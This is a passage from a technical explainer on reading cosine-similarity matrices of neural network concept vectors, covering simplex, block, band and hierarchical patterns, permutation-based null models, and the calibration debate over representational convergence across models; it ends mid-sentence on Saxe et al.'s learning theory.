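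Noise can also produce a near-zero entry. If a researcher averages too few texts, each concept vector contains random variation that the others don't share. When noise makes up half of each vector's squared length, a true cosine of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4. Resampling the texts can reveal this, because the noise changes from one sample to the next.

If the vectors are reliable, each concept may have its own direction in the network. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the number of nearly orthogonal directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A layer with a few thousand neurons can therefore represent far more than a few thousand concepts, as long as small overlaps between their directions do little harm.

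### Uniformly high entries and the simplex pattern

The simplest explanation for a matrix of equally high cosines is a shared component. If every vector has length 1 and is the sum of a common part and an individual part orthogonal to the common part and to the other individual parts, each cosine equals the common part's share of the squared length. In matrix B, that share is 40%. If every pair of K concepts has cosine c, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)c and the others are 1 − c.

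The matrix doesn't show what the shared component represents. In a matrix of emotions, it could be something about emotion, or just that all the texts were short stories. One way to find out is to add stories about unrelated subjects, such as plumbing. If their vectors are as similar to the emotion vectors as the emotion vectors are to one another, the shared component has little to do with emotion.

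Centring turns a perfectly uniform matrix, such as B, into a simplex pattern, with every off-diagonal cosine at

−1 / (K − 1)

With three concepts, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and the cosines between them are −0.5. With four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. No other arrangement of the same number of vectors can make all the cosines lower.

The best-known example is *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They kept training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the images of each class gathered around a single point, and the centred class means approached a simplex. With ten classes, the cosines in this layer's matrix all approach −0.11, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck", even though the network separates the classes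 almost perfectly.

But random vectors would give almost the same matrix after centring. To recognise neural collapse, a researcher also has to check how tightly individual images cluster around their class means, which a matrix of means does not show.

Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed a related trend across the layers of an image classifier trained on 100 classes. They used a factorisation to find groups of images that activate similar neurons, then computed the cosines between the groups' neuron patterns at three layers. In deeper layers, the matrices came closer to the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Their largest eigenvalues fell towards 1, the value of all the identity matrix's eigenvalues. The factorisation allows only non-negative values, so these cosines could not have become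 negative, as they are in a simplex. With 100 concepts, however, a simplex has cosines of about −0.01, which look the same as zero in a heatmap.

"Simplex" can also have a weaker meaning. Park et al., who developed the geometry of categorical concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, prove that the vectors for a natural set of categories form a simplex, meaning a triangle, a tetrahedron or a similar shape with more corners, whose sides can differ in length. Almost any set of vectors forms one when there are more dimensions than vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same kind of shape for categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The cosines between the vectors can also vary widely, so a simplex in this weaker sense doesn't imply a simplex pattern in the matrix.

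### Why a diffuse matrix does not show missing knowledge

A diffuse matrix does not show that a network has failed to learn how the concepts are related, though it is easily misread that way. A collapsed classifier's matrix, for example, is diffuse because the classifier separates the classes so well. A network could also store the concepts in nearly orthogonal directions and learn the relations between them in its later weights.

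The vectors can even contain the relations in a few dimensions that have little effect on the overall cosine. Suppose ten animals and ten vehicles each have 5% of their squared length along one axis, with animals on the positive side and vehicles on the negative side. The remaining 95% is different for every concept. The cosine between any two concepts is then either 0.05 or −0.05, and a heatmap with a colour scale from −1 to 1 would look blank off the diagonal. But the sign of a single coordinate separates the two groups. The split is also visible in the eigenvalues, since one is 1.95 and the other 19 are 0.95.

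In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found something similar in four language models. They studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, along with hierarchies of people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only the relations that a model got right in a multiple-choice test, so the model knew every relation they looked for.

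They compared three ways of computing a vector for each parent concept. The first averaged the activations of its children, much as researchers usually do for a similarity matrix. The second trained a linear classifier. The third estimated the model's map from a child's activation in an earlier layer to the parent's activation in a later one, then ran it backwards to find the earlier-layer directions that matter for the parent. For each child, they picked the parent whose vector had the largest inner product with the child's activation.

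| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Correct parent |
|---|---|
| Average of the children | 40% |
| Linear classifier | 55% |
| Map from child to parent | 75% |

With the parent labels shuffled, the third method was right less than 2% of the time in all four models. The useful information lay in relatively few dimensions, which differed between domains such as places and people. So averaged vectors missed most of the relations, even though the models had learned them and their activations contained many of them. The experiment measured how well the vectors identify parents and did not compare whole similarity matrices, but a matrix of averaged vectors could easily miss the same relations.

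### Blocks and nested blocks

Blocks appear when the concepts in a group share a component that other groups lack. With g equally distant groups of the same size, g − 1 equal eigenvalues separate the groups, and the rest are smaller. If the groups form larger groups, the blocks are nested. In the example with eight animals and plants, the eigenvalue of 2 separates animals from plants. The two eigenvalues of 0.8 separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the eigenvalues of 0.2 separate the members of each pair.

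*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) tests whether words in a category share a component, using word vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It takes nine categories of ten words each and removes from every word's vector the part that points along the vector for a category's name. On average, this lowers the cosines within categories more than between them, so at least part of the similarity within blocks comes from a component that the members share with the category's name.

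Concepts in the same block don't always have similar meanings. Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, trained a small version of the language model BERT to guess hidden words in Wikipedia. They linked two words if the model often mistook each for the other, and treated connected words as a cluster. Some clusters contained opposites, because words with opposite meanings often fit into the same sentences. "Hot" and "cold" can share a block for the same reason if their vectors reflect how the words are used.

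### Bands and circles

A band of high values along the diagonal that fades towards the top-right and bottom-left corners suggests that the concepts form a sequence, such as words for temperature. If the values rise again in those corners, the last concept is also close to the first, so the sequence is a cycle.

If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine depends only on how many months apart they are.

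| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

A circle lies in a plane, so only two eigenvalues can be above zero. They are equal because the circle is equally wide in every direction, and they add up to 12, so each is 6. Their eigenvectors list the sines and cosines of the months' angles.

There are no clusters here, since every month is as close to the next as to the one before. A clustering algorithm will still cut the circle into as many pieces as the researcher asks for. With four clusters, it might return December to February, March to May, and so on, like the seasons. But three-month groups starting in January or February fit just as well. All three divisions have a silhouette score of 0.57, which is high enough that a researcher could easily mistake any of them for a real grouping.

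Three tight clusters would have the same eigenvalues as the circle. If twelve concepts form three groups of four, with cosines of 1 within a group and −0.5 between groups, the matrix again has two eigenvalues of 6 and ten of 0. Plotting the concepts by their entries in the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 6 shows which structure is present, either a ring of twelve points or three points with four concepts at each.

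Months can also form both a block and a ring, and which one is visible depends on what else is in the matrix. In the BERT model that Tzach and colleagues trained, all twelve months fell into one cluster, which also contained "can" because "may" is both a month and a verb used like "can". A matrix of the whole vocabulary would probably show the months as a single block, and a reader would have to enlarge the block to see whether it contained a cycle.

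### Why months form a circle

Language models do arrange months roughly in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words appear near each other. Their theory covers simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors depend on a table with the entries

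M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together. M is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they co-occur three times as often. In an ideal case, the inner products of the learned vectors reproduce M exactly.

Suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so that March and May are related as August and October are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components of the months' vectors are then pairs of sine and cosine waves around the year, with equal eigenvalues within each pair. The slowest pair completes one cycle a year and gives the circle. The faster pairs add ripples to it, so a real set of months has more than two positive eigenvalues.

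The width of the band determines how clearly the circle stands out. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive for exponential decay, the eigenvalue of the nth pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is large if the similarity falls slowly around the year. The first pair's eigenvalue is then almost four times the second's, and the circle dominates. If σ is small, only close neighbours are similar, so the eigenvalues are nearly equal and the matrix looks almost diffuse, even though it contains a perfect cycle.

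A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, also gives wave-shaped components, but they don't come in equal pairs. The years form a rippled curve that doesn't close. A weighted sum of the components can recover the year, and each additional component makes the estimate more precise. The order is therefore spread over several dimensions, and the first alone shows it only roughly.

The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and representations inside large language models. The arrangement also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency varies with the time of year, because how often each month appears with those words still shows where it belongs. So a band in the matrix does not mean that the network learned the order from texts that list the months.

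*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the same reasoning beyond circles, to any group of symmetries that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. For celestial objects, which are naturally arranged on a sphere, the theory predicts spherical representations like those found in language models.

### Hierarchy from what concept vectors should do

Park et al. explain nested categories by asking what a concept vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make the next word more likely to be an animal. But it should not change the odds of a bird rather than a mammal, or the vector would represent more than "animal".

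This requirement leads directly to right angles. Because a word's score is an inner product with the activation, adding "animal" changes the log-odds between two words by

animal · (word 1 − word 2)

For any two animals this has to be zero, so every animal word has the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and an owl counts as an animal exactly as much as a dog does. Park et al. use this to prove that the "animal" vector is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". The vector for a specific concept is therefore the vector for the general concept plus a refinement at right angles to it.

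Such vectors produce nested blocks. If "animal", "mammal", "bird", "dog", "cat" and "owl" each add a step of length 1 along their own axis, the dog vector is the sum of the animal, mammal and dog steps. Dog shares two of its three steps with cat, one with owl and none with oak, so its cosines with them are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

Park et al. tested the theory on the whitened output vectors of Gemma 2B. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. The matrix of cosines between categories also resembled the matrix of their distances in WordNet.

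Shuffling the word vectors among the words removed the similarity between sibling categories, such as "bird" and "mammal". Parent and child categories remained similar because every word in "mammal" also belongs to "animal". Two averages that share vectors will overlap whatever the vectors mean. Part of a nested pattern can therefore come from how the researcher assigned words or texts to categories.

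Overlapping word lists can also create right angles. If the "animal" vector is the average of all the animal word vectors, the differences between those vectors and the average add up to zero, so their inner products with the average also average zero, even for random vectors. Park et al. found this in the shuffled data when they used every word. When they chose a separate random 70% of the words for each category, the cosines between a parent and the child's refinement moved to about −0.2 in the shuffled data but stayed near zero in the real data.

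These controls answered a criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which had found similar right angles for opposite emotions, meaningless categories and an untrained model's random vectors. In a layer with at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so the effect is only approximate there.

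Kiho Park, the lead author, agreed that the first version lacked sufficient baselines. But Park also estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

The objection about random directions is also weaker for this measurement than it seems. If the parent and child vectors were equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the parent and the difference "child minus parent" would be −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the child contains the parent's whole vector. When Park et al. gave categories random parents, the cosines were far from zero.

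The theory depends heavily on the choice of inner product. Without whitening, the right angles disappeared. Park et al. also showed that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between plants and animals by 5.1 on average, but changed those between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. The change is an inner product of the vectors and doesn't depend on the text the model has read, so this result confirms the geometry in another form and isn't separate evidence about behaviour.

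### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler origin for the same geometry. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other more often in text. In English Wikipedia, the average value of M, the co-occurrence measure that also explains the circle of months, falls to about 29% of its previous value with each step of distance in the hierarchy. The decay remains when they compare only pairs whose closest common ancestor is at the same depth.

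Nava and Wyart then consider an idealised hierarchy in which every general concept has exactly two children, down to the same depth everywhere. They assume that M depends only on the distance between two words in the tree. They prove two theorems about the eigenvectors of M:

1. Each eigenvector can take one of two forms. Either all the words at the same depth have the same value, or the eigenvector contrasts the two branches below one concept and is zero everywhere else.
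2. If M is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector that varies only with depth and has the same sign throughout. The leading contrast at each branching gives one sign to everything in one branch and the opposite sign to everything in the other. Its eigenvalue is at least as large for branchings near the top of the tree as for those further down.

The first theorem follows from symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a concept leaves all the distances unchanged, so a word outside them is equally far from both words in each matching pair inside. If one branch has positive values and the other has matching negative ones, their contributions to that word cancel. The second theorem's ordering holds because the calculation for a larger subtree contains the one for a smaller subtree, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest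 eigenvalue.

In a simple concept hierarchy, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If similarity halves with each step along the hierarchy, "bird" has a similarity of 0.5 to "animal", 0.25 to "fish" and 0.06 to "flower". The first four eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | What its eigenvector shows |
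|---|---|
| 2.64 | Same sign for all seven concepts, with values that vary by depth |
| 1.5 | Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
| 0.75 | Flower against tree |
| 0.75 | Bird against fish |

Because the last two contrasts have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. A researcher might therefore find a component with flower and bird on one side and tree and fish on the other, and try in vain to explain what flowers and birds have in common.

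For this reason, Nava and Wyart compared sets of eigenvectors rather than individual ones. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words below each of 21 general concepts. For each tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors of the real matrix overlapped with the space the theory predicts. A score of 1 means the two spaces are identical, and random spaces score k/15 on average.

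The overlap was clearly higher than for shuffled words, both in word2vec-style vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. It was also higher than in a stricter comparison where words were shuffled only within each tree, which keeps the same vectors but assigns them to the wrong places. Using smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 general concepts to be tested, and most passed the stricter comparison.

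The word2vec result is a less independent test of the theory than the Gemma result. Nava and Wyart built the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, without training a word2vec model, so the result mainly shows that real co-occurrences are regular enough for the theory to work despite the noise. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text, so they could more easily have differed from the theory's predictions.

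Nava and Wyart also repeated the right-angle test from Park et al. on vectors generated from the fitted decay curve alone. The cosines between parents and their children's refinements again clustered near zero, while random parents gave very different values. Word co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce roughly the geometry that Park et al. derived from the function of concept vectors.

This does not refute the functional account. Park et al. prove what the vectors must look like if each concept has a direction that changes it cleanly, but they don't explain why training would produce such directions. Nava and Wyart propose co-occurrence as the cause and also make a prediction about the order of the eigenvectors. But showing that co-occurrence could produce the pattern doesn't prove that it did so in Gemma, or settle whether the model uses the pattern.

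The accounts differ on small departures from a right angle. Park et al. treat these as imperfections, but the co-occurrence model predicts some of them even without noise. Comparing the predicted and actual departures for each parent and child in Gemma would be a sharper test than showing that both sets of cosines are close to zero.

Neither theory yet covers the middle layers, where researchers get most of their concept vectors. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words and found that the middle layer matched the predicted hierarchy much less closely than the output did, though still better than for shuffled words. The hierarchy may be less developed there, or it may be confined to a few dimensions, as Sakata and colleagues found in the intermediate layers of other models. If it is confined to a few dimensions, a matrix computed from all of them would understate it.

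## Testing the structure against chance

A block in a heatmap can come from chance, noise or the researcher's choice of words. To rule these out, researchers express the pattern as a number and compare it with the number a null model produces.

### Turning the pattern into a number

Here are four common measures for matrix A, the four-concept example with blocks, and matrix B, the one without.

| Measure | Matrix A | Matrix B |
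|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within groups minus average between groups | 0.6 | 0 |
| Silhouette score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 2.33 | 2.70 |
| Correlation with the animals-and-vehicles hypothesis | 1 | undefined |

The difference between groups is the easiest measure to interpret, but the researcher has to supply the groups. If we pair dog with car and cat with truck, the difference in matrix A falls to −0.3. The average can also hide the absence of a group. If the similarity of car and truck were only 0.2, the difference would still be 0.3 because dog and cat are so similar. The silhouette score also requires the researcher to supply groups, and graded data can score well on it.

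The effective number of dimensions, or participation ratio, needs no groups. Written with the eigenvalues λ, it is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

which gives 16 / 6.88 for A and 16 / 5.92 for B. A lower number means that the vectors vary along fewer directions, but a shared component lowers it too. A matrix with 0.9 in every off-diagonal cell has only 1.17 effective dimensions, fewer than A, and no blocks at all. Centring removes this problem here, giving 1.59 for A and 3 for B. Even then, the number doesn't identify the pattern: twelve months on a circle and three tight clusters of four both have exactly 2.

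Correlation with a hypothesis matrix can test any pattern that a researcher can write down, including bands and nested blocks, but it doesn't measure how large the differences in similarity are. If the similarities in A change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.404 and 0.398, the correlation is still 1.

### Shuffling concepts instead of entries

A permutation test keeps the vectors and reassigns their names at random, so "dog" might get the truck's vector. In the matrix, each row moves together with its column. The researcher recomputes the chosen measure after every shuffle and calculates

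p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

A small p means that random names rarely fit the matrix as well as the real ones do.

With only a few concepts, we can check every possible grouping instead of sampling. Four concepts can form two pairs in three ways. In matrix A, the real grouping gives a difference of 0.6 and the other two give −0.3, so p is 1/3 even though the blocks are perfect.

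| Concepts | Possible groupings | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 4, in two pairs | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6, in two threes | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8, in two fours | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10, in two fives | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12, in three fours | 5,775 | 0.0002 |

Shuffling the individual entries makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the entries can't vary independently. Each vector affects a whole row. If a dog is very similar to a wolf and the wolf is very similar to a fox, the dog cannot be very different from the fox. There are 15 ways to place the two 0.8s among the six cells of matrix A, so shuffling entries would give p = 1/15. For eight concepts in two perfect blocks of four, it would give about 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 35.

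The same error is easy to make with large matrices. The 171 emotions from the Claude study form 171 × 170 / 2 = 14,535 pairs, but each emotion appears in 170 of them. Suppose some concepts are more similar to everything than others are, so that each entry is the sum of a value for its row and a value for its column. The correlation between two such matrices equals the correlation between two lists of 171 values, which typically differs from zero by about 0.08 by chance. A test that treated the pairs as independent would give a typical difference of only 0.008, so a correlation of 0.1 would look like overwhelming evidence when it could easily be due to chance.

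Hollowell shuffled labels to test whether chance could explain the match between the first two principal components of Gemma's emotion vectors and human ratings of 45 emotions. None of 5,000 shuffles reached the observed correlation for either valence or arousal, so p was about 0.0002, the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles can give. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, although the arousal axis still depends on the word list.

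### A null model for the matrix itself

Shuffling names tests whether the names fit the matrix, but not whether the matrix has any structure, because the eigenvalues stay the same after every shuffle. A matrix could have two perfect blocks and still fail every test of the researcher's categories if the blocks cut across all of them.

A test for any kind of structure needs a null model that changes the vectors. One option is to reassign the texts to concepts at random before averaging them. For the emotions, a researcher could shuffle the stories within each topic, so that every artificial "emotion" still had 12 stories about each topic. The resulting vectors would differ only by noise. It is best to compare distances before centring and taking cosines, because cosines discard length and can make tiny random differences look as large as real ones.

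A stricter null model uses random vectors that match the real ones' spread in each direction. This keeps any dominant axes, such as valence, but removes gaps between groups. Emotion vectors that vary smoothly, without separate groups, would differ from the shuffled stories but not from these random vectors. The same matrix could therefore count as structured under one null model and diffuse under the other.

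If the researcher found the groups by clustering, they also need to cluster each random set of vectors separately, using the same algorithm and the same method for choosing the number of clusters.

### Reliability across texts

A pattern that depends on a few unusual texts should change when the texts change. To check for this, researchers can split the texts in half, compute a matrix from each half and correlate the off-diagonal entries. For the emotion stories, it makes sense to split by topic, so that stories about the same neighbour and fence don't end up in both halves.

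Each half has fewer texts than the full set, so its matrix is noisier. If the halves correlate at r, the standard estimate for the reliability of the full matrix is

2r / (1 + r)

For example, a correlation of 0.6 between halves gives a reliability of 0.75. Even a perfectly correct hypothesis matrix would then correlate with the measured one at about √0.75, or 0.87, so a researcher should judge a result of 0.7 against 0.87 rather than 1.

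A low correlation between halves can mean either that the vectors are noisy or that the matrix really is uniform, which leaves only noise to correlate. How much the entries change between halves helps distinguish the two cases. If every entry stays between 0.39 and 0.41 in both halves, the researcher has accurately measured a uniform matrix.

High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that both halves share, such as the habits of a single author.

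### Word form, frequency and topic

A block of animals could also reflect something else that animal words have in common, such as their length or how often they appear in text. Researchers can write a control matrix for each of these, for example with the number of shared letters or the difference in word frequency for every pair. They can then calculate how well the hypothesis fits once the control has explained what it can:

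(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the measured matrix and the hypothesis, r₂ between the measured matrix and the control, and r₃ between the hypothesis and the control. If these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.29, which means the control could account for much of the original 0.5.

Researchers can also restrict the shuffles. To control for frequency, they swap names only between words of similar frequency, so every shuffle keeps the frequency pattern. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend restricted shuffles whenever samples come in groups. Restricting the shuffles also shows when the data can't be used to separate category from frequency. If all the animal words are common and all the vehicle words are rare, no allowed shuffle changes the grouping, and p is 1.

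Hollowell used several such controls. Gemma's emotion matrix agreed at 0.907 with how the vectors responded together on ordinary documents, but two vectors might respond together only because some documents are emotional throughout. Subtracting each document's average response lowered the agreement only to 0.895. Leaving out every token that drew an extreme response from any emotion vector lowered it to 0.894. So neither document topic nor a few extreme tokens explains most of the match.

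Hollowell also compared Gemma's later layers with its input embeddings, which ignore context. The correlation with rated valence was already 0.48 in the embeddings and rose to 0.72 at layer 31. For arousal, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67. The baseline for judging how much the later layers organise emotions by valence is therefore 0.48 rather than zero.

### Testing whether two matrices agree

Testing whether two matrices agree is different from testing whether one matrix is structured. To build the null model for agreement, researchers shuffle the concept names in one matrix, which breaks the pairing between the two matrices' concepts but leaves the structure of each matrix intact. Comparing a matrix with a hypothesis matrix is a test of agreement.

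Suppose a second matrix has blocks as clear as those in matrix A, but for dog–car and cat–truck. Both matrices are structured, but they group the concepts differently, and the correlation between their off-diagonal entries is −0.5. By contrast, two copies of matrix B are identical but have no structure, and shuffling the names in one copy changes nothing.

The chance level depends on the measure of agreement. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues used to match layers, centres both Gram matrices, treats each as one long list of entries, and takes the cosine between the lists. The lists include the diagonal entries, which are positive in both matrices and stay on the diagonal after any shuffle, so chance agreement is above zero. Matrix A and the conflicting matrix have a CKA of 0.29, even though no pair is grouped together in both.

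Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all shuffles as

√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions after centring and n is the number of items. For two matrices like A it is 1.59 / 3, or 0.53. For two sets of 171 vectors with 8.39 effective dimensions each, the figure for Gemma's emotions, it is only about 0.05. RSA usually avoids this baseline by correlating only the off-diagonal entries, which gives an average of zero over all shuffles.

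The proportion of shared nearest neighbours has a simpler chance level, k / (n − 1) for k neighbours among n concepts. With 171 emotions, two unrelated matrices would share about 0.6 of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours on average. Gemma's early layers share 6.9 of the ten with layer 31.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that adding task-irrelevant activity can push both CKA and RSA towards zero while the original solution remains in part of the network.

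### How width and depth inflate agreement

The chance level became important in a dispute over whether different AI models are coming to represent the world the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that as vision and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. It proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compared to Plato's ideal reality.

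The main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the captions, so each gives a 1,024-by-1,024 similarity matrix for the same items. If the matrices of larger language models agree better with the vision model's, that is evidence of convergence.

Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models could score higher without representing the items more alike. The first is width, the number of neurons in a layer. For independent random vectors with d neurons and n items, CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 items, it is about 0.11 for 128 neurons and 0.80 for 4,096. Width also inflates the score when two networks share a signal. In their model of this case, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of items stays fixed, however weak the signal.

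The second reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs. If their scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

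Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with shuffles:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the highest, T.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer of one model. Recompute all the scores and take the highest again.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed, counting the real one among them.
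4. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

If T is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, the calibrated score is 0.29. Perfect agreement still gives 1. The second step has to repeat the search for the best layers. In simulations with unrelated models, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still gave deeper models an advantage.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its agreement with the vision model.

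| Measure of agreement | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, out of 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, out of 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance predicts, on both CKA and shared neighbours, but the rise in CKA with capability largely disappeared. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation, which is a fair reading of the rise but not of the agreement as a whole.

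A version of CKA that responds only to very close items showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

This weakens the original hypothesis's claim about distances more than it weakens the original evidence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and relied on shared neighbours instead. The trend in shared neighbours was almost unchanged after calibration.

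### Replies to the calibration result

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, and an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of common neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. Agreement was stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection.

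Shi and colleagues reply that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, so the test now compares items at a finer scale. The two accounts are largely compatible. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but much less on the order of items within them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared shared neighbours, which are local and ignore exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. After calibration, larger models' trees still tended to have more links in common. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the trend with model size flattened,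 and the same happened for neighbours. The paper concludes that the main difference is between shared relations and shared distances, rather than between local and global structure.

However, the tree partly reflects local structure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but with no clear trend in model size.

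Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on the effective number of dimensions, which varies between layers. When the procedure takes the highest score after each shuffle, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if the real maximum comes from another pair. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can erase or reverse the trend with size. They measured this in four families of language models, using the rank correlation between size and CKA.

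| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results for a version of CKA with a chance level of zero add to the doubt. Calibration changed its trends within families by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues saw the trend for their corrected CKA vanish across all models. Mixing families may explain some of that difference, since families differ in more than size.

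The fixed-layer result also has weaknesses. It holds when the researchers limit extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues did, but without that step the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changes from 0.70 to −1.00. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so the p-value for a trend within either family can't be below 1/6.

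## How structure forms during training and within a prompt

A similarity matrix shows how a network arranges its concepts at one moment. Researchers can watch the arrangement form by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and computing a matrix from each. They can also compute matrices at different points in a long prompt given to a trained language model.

### Making the matrices comparable

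The matrices in a series should differ only because the network has changed, so every checkpoint needs the same concepts, texts, tokens, layer and similarity measure.

The row order also has to stay fixed across checkpoints. An order taken from the last checkpoint favours the structure present at the end and would scatter a group that forms early and later dissolves across the heatmap. Ordering the rows by categories chosen in advance avoids this.

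Every matrix in the series also needs the same colour scale. If the plotting software sets the scale separately for each matrix, faint early blocks look as strong as the final ones, and the structure seems to have been there from the start.

Centring matters because the shared component can change during training. If it shrinks from 90% to 50% of each vector's squared length, cosines of 0.9 fall to 0.5, and the concepts seem to have moved apart even though their individual parts are the same. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean removes this effect. But the vectors may nearly coincide early in training, so it helps to also report the average length of the centred vectors.

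### Why broad categories separate first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the whole course of learning for a simple network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly.

They split the associations between items and properties into *modes*, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, another separates the canary from the salmon, and a third separates the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger for the broad split because it explains more of the data. The network's own version of the mode has strength a, which grows as

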